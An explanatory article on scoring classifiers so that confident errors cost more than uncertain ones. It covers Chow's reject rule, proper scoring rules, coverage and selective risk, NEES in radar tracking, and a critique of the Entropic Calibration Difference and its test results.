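# Penalising confident errors more heavily than uncertain answers in safety-critical classifiers

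## Why a confident mistake can cost more than an admission of doubt

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as tumour or no tumour for a scan, or spam or not spam for a message. Most classifiers also attach a probability to each answer, called the confidence. Testers usually grade a classifier by counting its right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer given at 55% confidence counts the same as one given at 99.9%. This is mostly fine for sorting email. But when the output triggers an action that nobody double-checks, the 99.9% error is more dangerous, and researchers in several fields have built scores and training methods that penalise it more heavily.

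A camera system at an airport might judge whether the runway is clear for the next landing and, for one approach, output "clear" at 97%. The system is calibrated at that level if about 97 in 100 of the answers it gave at 97% were right. If only 85 in 100 were right, it is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are more extreme than its results justify. Under-confidence is the reverse. The system may also be able to abstain, meaning that it withholds an answer and hands the case to the controller in the tower. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers itself.

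A runway classifier makes a confident error when it reports "clear" at 97% confidence while a maintenance truck is on the tarmac. Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors, because 3 of every 100 answers it gives at 97% confidence are wrong. Calibration also does not make a system useful. If the runway is clear on 99% of approaches, a program that ignores the camera and always outputs "clear, 99%" is calibrated but will never detect a truck.

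### What the argument depends on

The case for charging confident errors more rests on four premises about what happens after the classifier has produced its output:

- A confident answer leads to action, and nobody checks it first.
- A doubtful answer leads to a check.
- Someone or something is available to make the check in time.
- The check costs less than the error it would prevent.

If all four conditions hold, the harm a wrong answer does depends on the confidence reported with it. A controller told with 60% confidence that the runway is clear looks out of the window and sees the truck, whereas at 99% the controller doesn't check and the aircraft lands.

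Rabanser (2025) gives real-world examples in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on classifiers that abstain. A self-driving car in dense fog can slow down or stop if its uncertainty estimate is good, a diagnostic model can flag an unclear tumour for a radiologist, and a lender's model can pass borderline applications to a human analyst. Admitting doubt is useful in these cases because the system can fall back on braking or on a person's judgement.

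Many doubtful answers are right, so many checks find nothing. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how its burden, c, compares with the expected loss from skipping it. If L is the loss from an uncaught error and p is the probability that the answer is right, the check is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. For example, if L is 1,000 times the burden of a controller looking out of the window, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 1,000. Checks can also miss errors. If the controller would spot only half of the trucks at night, looking is half as valuable, and the chance of error must be above 1 in 500 for it to be worthwhile.

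The argument therefore depends on how and where the classifier is used. An organisation gains nothing from a better confidence figure if it never reads the figure or if it checks every case anyway. An admission of doubt may also bring no benefit where there is nobody to ask and no safe action to fall back on, as can happen in a moving car.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a scorer gives +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

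p − k(1 − p)

and abstaining has a score of 0. Answering is better when p − k + kp > 0, which rearranges to

p > k / (1 + k).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Break-even confidence | Chance of error above which abstaining is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
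| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

The formula means that one error cancels out k correct answers. High thresholds require large penalties, and raising the break-even confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the penalty by eleven. When k = 0, as in an exam with no negative marking, the break-even confidence is 0, so a guess is always at least as good as a blank. With only two categories, the penalty must exceed 1 before abstaining is useful, because the more probable answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right and the break-even confidence at k = 1 is only 50%.

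The penalty of −k is flat, so a wrong answer at 0.91 confidence receives the same penalty as one at 0.999. It still works as a coarse confidence penalty with two levels, because a system tuned for this score answers only above the break-even confidence and abstains on doubtful cases, which avoids the penalty.

Abstaining is seldom free, though. When the runway system abstains, the controller loses time and the aircraft may have to go around, which burns fuel and holds up the queue. If the scorer charges an amount a for each abstention, answering is better when p − k(1 − p) > −a, or

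p > (k − a) / (1 + k).

With an error penalty of k = 9, an abstention penalty of a = 1 lowers the break-even confidence from 0.9 to 0.8. Once a equals k, abstaining is penalised as heavily as being wrong, so the system should always answer.

### Chow's rule and its weak points

Engineers know this result as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a machine reading printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. In the form now standard, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best policy is to answer when p exceeds 1 − c and reject the case otherwise. Scoring +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for a rejection gives the same rule with c = 1/(1 + k), so a penalty of 9 corresponds to a rejection loss of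 0.1.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-category case. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer positive when the probability of the positive category is above 0.8, answer negative when it is below 0.2, and reject everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the system only needs to place each case on the correct side of the thresholds, which is much easier than getting every probability right.

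The cost of rejecting can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), where x is the case. At the airport, a check at a quiet hour with an idle controller would have a low c and so a high threshold, while the same check in the evening rush would have a higher c and a lower threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the most general form, in which different mistakes can have any losses. For each case, the classifier chooses the answer with the smallest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is larger than the cost of rejecting.

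All of this assumes that p is correct. Suppose the runway system reports 0.95 on a batch of cases but is right on only 80% of them. With k = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the system answers every case and scores an average of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1. Abstaining on the whole batch would have scored 0. The penalty and the rule are sound, but the system's overconfidence makes it answer when it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

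Another remedy is to recalibrate. In Platt scaling, for instance, engineers fit an S-shaped curve on spare data and use it to convert the classifier's raw scores into probabilities that better match observed frequencies. This corrects the scale but keeps the cases in the same order, and Rabanser shows why that limits the method. If a classifier gives its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones, no curve that preserves the order can correct the ranking, and any threshold that accepts the right answers also accepts the wrong ones.

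Another gap in Chow's rule, perhaps the worst for safety work, is that it deals with ambiguous cases but not novel ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes these two reasons for rejection. A case is ambiguous when the categories overlap or the model is too simple to separate them, as when fog makes a truck and an empty patch of tarmac look alike. A case is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. The common kind of classifier learns only where the boundary between categories lies, not how unusual a case is. It can therefore label an object of a kind absent from training "clear" with enough confidence to pass a confidence threshold. Catching such cases takes a separate test of how far the input lies from the training data.

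### Grading the probability itself

A threshold uses very little of the information in a probability. The alternative is to have the system report its probabilities and, once the outcome is known, penalise it based on the probability it gave that outcome.

The obvious penalty, equal to the probability placed on the wrong answer, grows with confidence, but a system trained on it would learn to claim certainty. A wrong answer at 95% confidence receives a penalty of 0.95, and one at 60% receives 0.60. If a runway is clear with probability 0.8, reporting 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while reporting 1.0 has an expected penalty of only 0.2.

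Statisticians avoid the trap with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes, and strictly proper if only that report is best. Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in practice:

- The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
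- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true.

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected penalty is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when f = p, so honest reporting minimises the expected penalty.

The two rules part company on bad misses.

| Probability given to what turned out true | Brier score | Log loss |
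|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so lowering the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 0.19 to the penalty. Log loss adds about 2.30 for every tenfold drop and has no upper limit, so a system that gave the actual outcome a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule where the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters. Runway monitoring seems to be such a case. An airport with hundreds of landings a day has good reason to care whether the chance of an undetected truck is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but the Brier score is almost the same for both.

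Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single case can outweigh all the others in a test. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer in 999 of 1,000 cases, and one in a million in the remaining case. The 999 good answers add about 10 to the total loss, and the single miss adds 13.8. The designer wants this heavy penalty if the miss is a genuine confident error, but the penalty is just as large if someone mislabelled the photograph.

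### A proper rule can still be lopsided

A proper scoring rule can penalise exaggeration and understatement unequally, even though neither improves the expected score. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and two systems are each off by 0.15, one reporting 0.95 and the other 0.65. The figures below show how much each system's expected penalty exceeds that of an honest report of 0.8.

| Report (true probability 0.8) | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
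|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.140 | 0.0225 |
| 0.65 (under-confident) | 0.054 | 0.0225 |

If an outcome's true probability is 0.8, the excess expected log loss is about two and a half times as large for a forecast of 0.95 as for one of 0.65. Machete (2011) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, with two categories, log loss always penalises overconfidence in the likelier outcome more than underconfidence of the same size. The Brier score penalises both equally. The spherical rule, which is also strictly proper, penalises underconfidence more. It divides the probability given to the truth by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and in the same example its excess penalty is 0.015 for reporting 0.95 and 0.025 for reporting 0.65.

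The extra penalty for overconfidence is limited. When the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.65 gives about the same expected log loss as reporting 0.91, so an understatement of 15 points is penalised about as much as an overstatement of 11. Reporting 0.85 still scores better than reporting 0.65. Under all three rules, the best report is still 0.8, so a well-informed forecaster gains nothing by hedging. The extra penalty matters when forecasts are off, as they always are to some degree, and someone uses the score to fit a model or to choose between two imperfect ones.

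Machete concludes that choosing a scoring rule means choosing which direction of error one prefers, and that the choice must depend on the application. For seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain he favours log loss, because water companies that underestimate the chance of drought may run short. For forecasts of extreme inflation he favours the spherical rule, because an overestimate could set off panic buying. Safety-critical classifiers are usually closer to the drought case, but only if the premises about checking hold.

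### Confidence penalties and error-type costs

In the drought example, being too sure and missing the dangerous event are the same mistake, because the dangerous event is also the unlikely one. This overlap is common in safety work, which helps explain why people confuse confidence penalties with error-type costs. A confidence penalty depends on how sure the system was, whereas an error-type cost depends on which mistake it made. For example, a system that reports "clear" when a truck is on the runway may kill people, while one that reports "blocked" when the runway is empty wastes some fuel. Rabanser gives the medical equivalent, in which failing to detect a disease is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test.

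Log loss takes no account of this difference. A wrong "clear" at 99% and a wrong "blocked" at 99% each cost 4.61.

Penalties that depend on the type of error can lead a classifier to give answers that are almost certainly false. Suppose a runway classifier cannot abstain and receives a penalty of 100 for a false "clear" and 1 for a false "blocked". If the runway is clear with probability q, the expected penalty is 100(1 − q) for outputting "clear" and q for outputting "blocked". The classifier should therefore output "clear" only when q exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. At q = 0.98 it should output "blocked", even though that answer has a 98% chance of being wrong. This may be the right instruction to give the aircraft, but it is a badly misleading statement about the runway, and controllers who see "blocked" for an empty runway day after day will probably stop paying attention to it.

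If the system can also abstain, at a cost of 0.5, then under the general rule of Franc and colleagues it should output "clear" when q is above 0.995, output "blocked" when q is below 0.5, and pass everything in between to the controller. The option to abstain creates this wide middle band, and the unequal costs of the two mistakes shift it towards the "clear" end. A designer can have both, but has to choose each one deliberately. Changing the 100 to 1 cost ratio will not correct an overconfident system, and log loss will not penalise a false "clear" more than a false "blocked". Setting the costs is a separate problem, and published cost tables derive them in quite different ways.

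### Why the error rate needs coverage beside it

A system that abstains on every case makes no errors, but the controller still has to judge every runway. Under the scheme of +1, −k and 0 it scores 0, which beats any system that loses more points through errors than it gains from right answers. Hendrickx and colleagues call a system inadequate for practical use if it answers nearly everything with low accuracy or hardly anything with high accuracy.

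Franc and colleagues evaluate a classifier that can decline to answer by two quantities that trade off against each other. Coverage is the probability that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the cases it answers. If every error counts equally, this is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. For a system that never answers, that is zero divided by zero, so its error rate is undefined rather than zero.

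Suppose two runway systems each see 1,000 approaches. One answers all of them and makes 50 errors, an error rate of 5%. The other answers only 600 and makes 6 errors, a rate of 1%. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −k, the first system leads by 800 to 576 when k = 3, and the second leads by 540 to 500 when k = 9. The order changes at a k of about 8. Choosing between the systems therefore requires deciding how heavily to penalise an error, even when their error rates and coverage are known.

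A single pair of figures describes a classifier's performance at only one threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show performance across thresholds, the error-reject curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases rejected as the threshold rises. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same idea with accuracy on the vertical axis. A system that abstained at random would give a flat line, because rejecting random cases leaves the error rate on the rest unchanged. A steep fall in errors over the first few rejections means the system is abstaining on the cases it would have got wrong.

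Some designers do not specify a cost for abstaining, which can be very hard to state. Franc and colleagues point to cases where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units, as damaged aircraft and minutes of delay would be at the airport. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the alternatives, which are to fix a target coverage and minimise the risk on the answered cases, or to fix a target risk and maximise coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches, like Chow's cost-based one, lead to a strategy of answering cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejecting those above it, with random choice needed at most for cases exactly at the cut-off. A contract that requires 95% coverage therefore implies a cost for abstaining, even if nobody has calculated it.

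Overall coverage can also hide which people or situations go unanswered. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to be artificially uncertain about chosen groups of people, then refuse them service under the pretence of caution, while the model's accuracy elsewhere stays high. A similar result could occur at the airport without any bad intent. With 95% coverage, the camera could answer on every clear day and abstain whenever there is fog, which is when the controller cannot see the runway either.

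## Target tracking and the calibration measure borrowed from it

A radar tracker is a program that follows an aircraft or ship through a series of imprecise readings. It has no controller to pass hard cases to. After each reading, it estimates the target's position and how far off that position may be, then uses the stated uncertainty to weight the next reading. If that uncertainty is too small, the tracker gives too little weight to the next reading, the one check that could expose the mistake. Tracking engineers have had a measure of this kind of overconfidence since the 1980s. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues adapted it for classifiers in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025).

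### How an overconfident filter loses its target

Most trackers estimate position with a Kalman filter or one of its relatives, which *A crash course in basic single-scan target tracking (abridged)* (2018) sets out as two alternating steps. In the prediction step, the filter moves its last estimate forward using a model of how the target moves, and enlarges the uncertainty to allow for changes of course. In the update step, it combines the prediction with a new reading. In one dimension, the weight on the new reading is

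K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) that the filter reports for its prediction, and R is the variance of the reading. The estimate moves a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the reading, and the reported variance shrinks to (1 − K) × P. If P and R are equal, the new estimate lies halfway between the two. If P is tiny, the reading hardly counts. In several dimensions, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. It holds the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how errors in different coordinates go together.

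This formula uses the P that the filter has calculated, not the filter's real error, and that P is only as accurate as the model of motion behind it. Suppose a harbour radar whose readings have a standard deviation of 50 m is following an anchored ship, and the filter's model assumes that the ship never moves. After 100 readings, the estimate is their average, with a reported standard deviation of 5 m, and the next reading gets a weight of about 1%. These values are correct as long as the ship stays where it is. If the ship slips its anchor and drifts 10 m between successive readings, then thirteen readings later it is 130 m away, but the estimate has moved only 8 m and the reported standard deviation has fallen to 4.7 m.

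The problem gets worse because trackers also discard readings. Radars pick up waves, birds and other ships, so a tracker accepts only readings within a plausible distance of its prediction. This is called gating, and the plausible distance depends on P + R. In the harbour example, a gate that should admit 99% of genuine readings extends 129 m either side of the estimate. By the fourteenth reading after the ship breaks loose, readings are on average 132 m from the estimate, so the gate excludes about half of them. Within a few more readings, it excludes nearly all of them. The tracker then keeps its estimate near the old anchorage and reports a small error while the ship drifts out of the harbour.

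Engineers call this "divergence" or "track loss". *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) connects it to overconfidence in simulated tracking. When the simulated readings included outliers, the ordinary Kalman filter's position errors and overconfidence were both too large to fit on the plots.

An unrealistic covariance can also cause problems beyond the filter. Drummond, Perrella and Waugh (2006), in *On target track covariance consistency*, point out that it causes the tracker to attach readings to the wrong targets and misleads whoever uses the track afterwards, including the people deciding whether to fire at the target. They add that engineers had put far more effort into accurate positions than into realistic covariances.

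### Measuring it with NEES

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) compares the error a filter made with the error it reported. In one dimension it is

NEES = (true position − estimated position)² / reported variance

and engineers average it over many runs. It requires the true position, so they calculate it in simulations or in trials with a more accurate reference instrument. A filter with a realistic variance averages 1. With d coordinates, the covariance matrix replaces the variance and the expected average is d.

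Suppose a filter's errors have a standard deviation of 100 m.

- If it reports a standard deviation of 20 m, its average NEES is 100² / 20² = 25, so it is overconfident.
- If it reports 500 m, its average NEES is 100² / 500² = 0.04, so it is under-confident.

A single run is weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated filter in one dimension exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. Engineers therefore test whether the average over many runs differs from d by more than chance would explain.

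Recent systems far exceed the target NEES. *CANMOT* (2026) tracks the objects around a self-driving car and finds average NEES values of about 40 to 50 for filters with standard noise settings, where 9 is expected. The average was still 20.4 after the motion model was tuned separately for each class of object. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) tests four filters that estimate a vehicle's own position from laser scans. The regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. Even on runs where a filter's average error was within 5 m, the median NEES was between 1,000 and 100,000. All four filters treat their map as exact, which seems to be the cause.

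A filter can look under-confident to its operators while being overconfident about position. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated drone tracker with an average NEES of 23.29 against an expected 4. The range readings were consistently about 8 m short but varied by only 2.3 m, so each one made the filter more confident in the wrong position. A second statistic, which compares readings with predicted readings and needs no true position, was below its expected value, which on its own would suggest under-confidence. The paper concludes that later stages of the system should not use this filter's uncertainty for gating.

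The average NEES can also equal its expected value when the covariance is wrong. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (Forsling, Julier and Hendeby, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the filter reports the correct variance for each coordinate but omits the positive correlation between the two errors. The average NEES is still 2, the expected value, because overconfidence in one direction cancels underconfidence in another. After scaling by the reported uncertainty, the true variance is 25% larger than the filter reports along one diagonal and 25% smaller along the other.

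### What under-confidence costs a tracker

Suppose a filter's prediction has a typical error of 20 m and a radar reading has a typical error of 50 m. With the correct variance, the filter gives the new reading a weight of 0.14, and the update reduces the error to 18.6 m. If the filter instead overstates its prediction's uncertainty as 200 m, the weight rises to 0.94 and the update increases the error from 20 m to 47 m, because it replaces a good prediction with nearly the raw reading.

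The gate also becomes almost four times as wide in this example, so in two dimensions it covers about 15 times the area and admits about 15 times as many false echoes. Where ships sail close together, wide gates overlap, and the tracker has more chances to attach one ship's echo to another ship's track.

However large the reported variance, though, overweighting the reading cannot push the error above the radar's own 50 m, as long as the echo comes from the right ship. The error of the filter following the drifting ship had no such limit and grew for as long as the ship kept drifting. This is a good reason to worry more about overconfidence, although it is weaker in crowded waters, where a filter with a wide gate can also lose the target by following the wrong echo.

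### Do trackers want the asymmetry?

A filter that understates its standard deviation by a factor of five has an average NEES 24 above the ideal value of 1, while one that overstates it by the same factor is only 0.96 below. Sumler and colleagues describe this heavier penalty for overconfidence as one of the main things they borrowed from NEES. But Li, Zhao and Jilkov listed it first among the drawbacks of NEES in *Estimator's Credibility and Its Measures* (2002), the paper Sumler and colleagues cite as their source.

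Li and colleagues argue that averaging NEES across runs can mislead, because overconfident runs dominate the average. If the true squared error is 100 times the reported one in one run and a hundredth of it in another, the two reports are equally wrong about the filter's accuracy, but the first run has a NEES of 100 per coordinate and the second 0.01. With ten runs under-confident by that factor and one overconfident by it, the average is about 9.1, so the filter looks overconfident even though it was under-confident in ten runs out of eleven.

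They instead propose a noncredibility index (NCI), which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each run's NEES to that of a perfectly calibrated filter. Over-confidence and under-confidence by the same factor then get scores of equal size and opposite sign, and the eleven runs average about −16, which correctly indicates under-confidence. *Measuring estimator's credibility* (2006) later called such indices far superior to the measure then in use, and Forsling and colleagues still list the asymmetry of NEES as a drawback.

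Tracking researchers who study the measure mostly consider its asymmetry a defect. They wanted to know how far a filter's stated uncertainty is from the truth, not how much harm the discrepancy does. Li and colleagues note that the overconfident run in their comparison is worse for accuracy, but treat that as a separate matter. A designer who cares about harm can reasonably want the asymmetry, but the paper that Sumler and colleagues cite does not support that choice.

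The symmetric index also has a weakness. If a filter understates its standard deviation fivefold in half its runs and overstates it fivefold in the other half, its NCI is 0, the same as a perfect filter's. Its average NEES is 12.5, which is at least high enough to reveal a problem.

Log loss is a third option. The table shows how the three measures score a filter whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 m.

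| Reported standard deviation | Average NEES | NCI | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (overconfident) | 25 | +14 | 10.4 |
| 100 m (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 m (under-confident) | 0.04 | −14 | 1.1 |

Log loss penalises the overconfident report about nine times as heavily as the under-confident one, but the correct report still scores best. NEES, by contrast, is lowest for a filter that reports infinite variance, so engineers aim for a value of 1 rather than minimising it.

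Yan, Hsu and Sun (2025), in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch*, use the asymmetry to diagnose faults in a filter. They pair log loss with the energy score, which is based on distances between the predicted positions and the true one and penalises under-confidence more than overconfidence, the opposite of log loss. They first test for a constant bias, which raises NEES as overconfidence does, then scale the filter's reported covariance up and down and compare how the two scores respond. In simulations, this identified the right fault, or the absence of one, in 80% to 100% of trials. The comparison with NEES alone overstates the method's advantage, because their NEES method recognised only 6% of the well-calibrated filters, whereas an ordinary test at the 95% level should pass about 95% of them.

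### From NEES to classifiers

Sumler and colleagues argue that classifiers need the same preference for caution, using the example of a program that judges whether an aircraft can land safely. They call this property safe calibration and measure it with the Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD).

The ECD is the model's actual log loss minus the log loss its own probabilities imply. A model that gives a case a probability p of belonging to category 1 should, if p is right, have an average log loss of

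−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This quantity is the entropy of the prediction. It is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because a model that is nearly certain should nearly always be right. The actual log loss is −log p if the case does belong to category 1. Subtracting the expected from the actual gives

−log p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) = (p − 1) log(p / (1 − p)).

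If the case belongs to the other category, the same subtraction gives p log(p / (1 − p)). With x = 1 for category 1 and x = 0 otherwise, a single formula covers both:

ECD = (p − x) log(p / (1 − p)).

The score for a model is the average over all its cases. Positive averages indicate overconfidence and negative ones under-confidence.

| Confidence in the answer | ECD if right | ECD if wrong | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong |
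|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.24 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | +1.98 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | +4.55 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

At 0.9 confidence, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model that is right on 90% of those answers averages zero. For a confident error, the ECD is almost the same as the log loss. They differ mainly on doubtful answers. At 50% confidence, the penalty is 0.69 under log loss and zero under the ECD.

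If a model reports p and category 1 turns out true with frequency q, its average ECD is (p − q) × log(p / (1 − p)). A model that reports 90% and is right 80% of the time scores +0.22, and one that reports 90% and is right every time scores −0.22. At a given stated confidence, overconfidence and underconfidence therefore have equal weight, which the table does not make clear. The multiplier, log(p / (1 − p)), rises from 0.4 at 60% confidence to 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy changes the score far more when the model is confident.

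NEES emerges from the same subtraction when the prediction is a bell curve. In one dimension, the log loss of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, for an error e, is

½ log(2πσ²) + e² / (2σ²).

If σ is right, e² averages σ², so the expected log loss is ½ log(2πσ²) + ½. The logarithms cancel, which leaves

ECD = ½ (e² / σ² − 1).

The ECD is (average NEES − 1)/2 for one coordinate and (average NEES − d)/2 for d coordinates, where the average is over runs. The filter with an average NEES of 25 has an ECD of +12, and the filter with an average NEES of 0.04 has an ECD of −0.48.

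*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also measures the gap between entropy and log loss, but in language models and with the subtraction reversed, so a negative value means overconfidence. It finds that the entropy of a model's own text rises as the text gets longer, while the model's log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly.

### What expected calibration error misses

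The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If the "clear" reports in one bin of a runway system's predictions have an average stated probability of 95% and are right 85% of the time, the difference for that bin is 0.10. The ECE depends partly on how many bins the tester chooses.

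The weighting can hide the errors that matter most for safety. A February 2025 preprint of the ECD paper, also by Sumler and colleagues, tests a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese. Among sentences that the model gave a probability above 90% of being hate speech, the true frequency was about 30 points lower than predicted. Yet the model's overall ECE was only 0.077. The figures for each bin imply that no more than about 11% of the sentences were in that top bin, so the other bins diluted the gap. The model's ECD was 0.48, compared with 0.06 for a model that classified pictures of cats and dogs.

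(The preprint also contains a simulation that is best left out of account. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds, which would typically turn a true 10% into something between 6% and 15%. The preprint reports an average gap of 22 points in the lowest bin, which is far too large for that noise, and the later workshop version omits the simulation.)

ECE also doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The expected signed calibration error (ESCE) is meant to show this by keeping the sign of each gap, but positive and negative gaps can cancel. Suppose the runway system gives "clear" a probability of 95% on half its approaches, of which 85% are clear, and 5% on the other half, of which 15% are clear. The system is overconfident in both cases, but the signed gaps are −0.10 and +0.10, so the ESCE is 0 while the ECE is 0.10.

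The ECD gets this example right, with a score of +0.29, but overconfidence and under-confidence can still cancel out in other cases. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 90%, and 96% of the time when it reports 70%, and gives both answers equally often, its ECD is almost exactly 0. Under-confidence on the easier decisions, reported at 70%, offsets overconfidence on those reported at 90%, which nobody checks. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this by adding up the overconfident and under-confident gaps separately, so a tester sees a figure for each.

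### The tests on income and customer records

In the workshop version, published in December 2025, Sumler and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which people have a high income (the Adult Income dataset) and which customers will leave a telephone company (the Telco Customer Churn dataset). They tested each network's raw probabilities and two recalibrated versions, one with Platt scaling and one with isotonic regression (which fits a rising series of steps).

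A raw ECD or ECE is hard to interpret, so resampling was used to estimate how high each score could be by chance if the model had no fault. Any model that scored above that threshold failed. The threshold is in brackets in the table.

| Records and version | ECE | Verdict | ECD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco, raw | 0.0352 (0.0665) | pass | 0.0419 (0.0236) | fail |
| Telco, Platt | 0.0304 (0.0674) | pass | 0.0253 (0.0238) | fail |
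| Telco, isotonic | 0.0417 (0.0500) | pass | 0.0476 (0.0233) | fail |
| Adult Income, raw | 0.0695 (0.0088) | fail | 0.2307 (0.0067) | fail |
| Adult Income, Platt | 0.0247 (0.0114) | fail | −0.0057 (0.0081) | pass |
| Adult Income, isotonic | 0.0081 (0.0159) | pass | −0.0028 (0.0083) | pass |

On Telco, all three versions pass on ECE and fail on the ECD. Sumler and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can look well calibrated and still make overconfident predictions, and their plots do show some overconfidence at the higher probabilities. But the evidence is weaker than three failures out of three suggests. The Platt version fails by only 0.0015, and ECE's thresholds are three to eight times as high on Telco as on Adult Income, so a version needed a much larger gap to fail on ECE there. The ECD test may simply have been more sensitive on these records.

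The verdicts reverse on Adult Income with Platt scaling, mostly because of how the ECD test is designed. A model can fail on ECE for gaps in either direction, but it fails the ECD test only if its score is too high. A slightly under-confident model with a score of −0.0057 therefore cannot fail, and neither could an extremely under-confident one. This fits a preference for caution, but a pass means only that the test found no significant overconfidence on balance.

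They also tried the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. In most of these tests its thresholds were so close to 1 that scores around 0.94 passed, which makes it nearly useless here.

### The image tests and the multi-class formula

The paper then tests networks that sort photographs into 10 (CIFAR-10), 100 (CIFAR-100) or 1,000 (ImageNet) categories. ResNet and VGG are standard designs for these networks. The recalibrated versions use temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor. All twelve versions fail on ECE. The ECD results, again with thresholds in brackets, are more mixed.

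| Images and network | ECD, raw | Verdict | ECD, recalibrated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 0.283 (0.045) | fail | 0.149 (0.123) | fail |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.371 (0.014) | fail | 0.189 (0.066) | fail |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | 1.432 (0.518) | fail | 1.126 (1.051) | fail |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 1.970 (0.112) | fail | 1.220 (0.424) | fail |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.875 (4.126) | pass | 0.555 (2.664) | pass |
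| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 0.855 (0.684) | fail | 0.826 (1.276) | pass |

The ImageNet rows are odd. Sumler and colleagues say the raw ResNet50 passes because most of its probabilities are under-confident, but its score is +0.875, and a positive score is supposed to mean overconfidence. The threshold of 4.126 is also strange, because it apparently means a score could get that high by chance alone, even though a model with no calibration fault should average about 0.

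The likely explanation is a shortcut in the formula. The general definition of the ECD works for any number of categories. For more than two, though, the paper suggests a simplified form that looks only at the probability given to the true category, p, and scores it as

(p − 1) log(p / (1 − p)).

The simplified form treats all the categories except the true one as a single category. Suppose a model has no idea which of ten categories is right and gives each a probability of 0.1. Under the general definition, the actual and expected log loss are both log 10, so the ECD is 0. The simplified form gives −0.9 × log(1/9) = +1.98, the same score as a two-category model that was 90% confident and wrong, because it counts the 0.9 spread over nine categories as if it were all on one.

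With many categories, even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a high positive score. The high thresholds suggest that the image tests used the simplified form. Resampling partly makes up for the fault, because it raises the threshold along with the score, but a tester can no longer use the sign of the score to determine which way the model errs.

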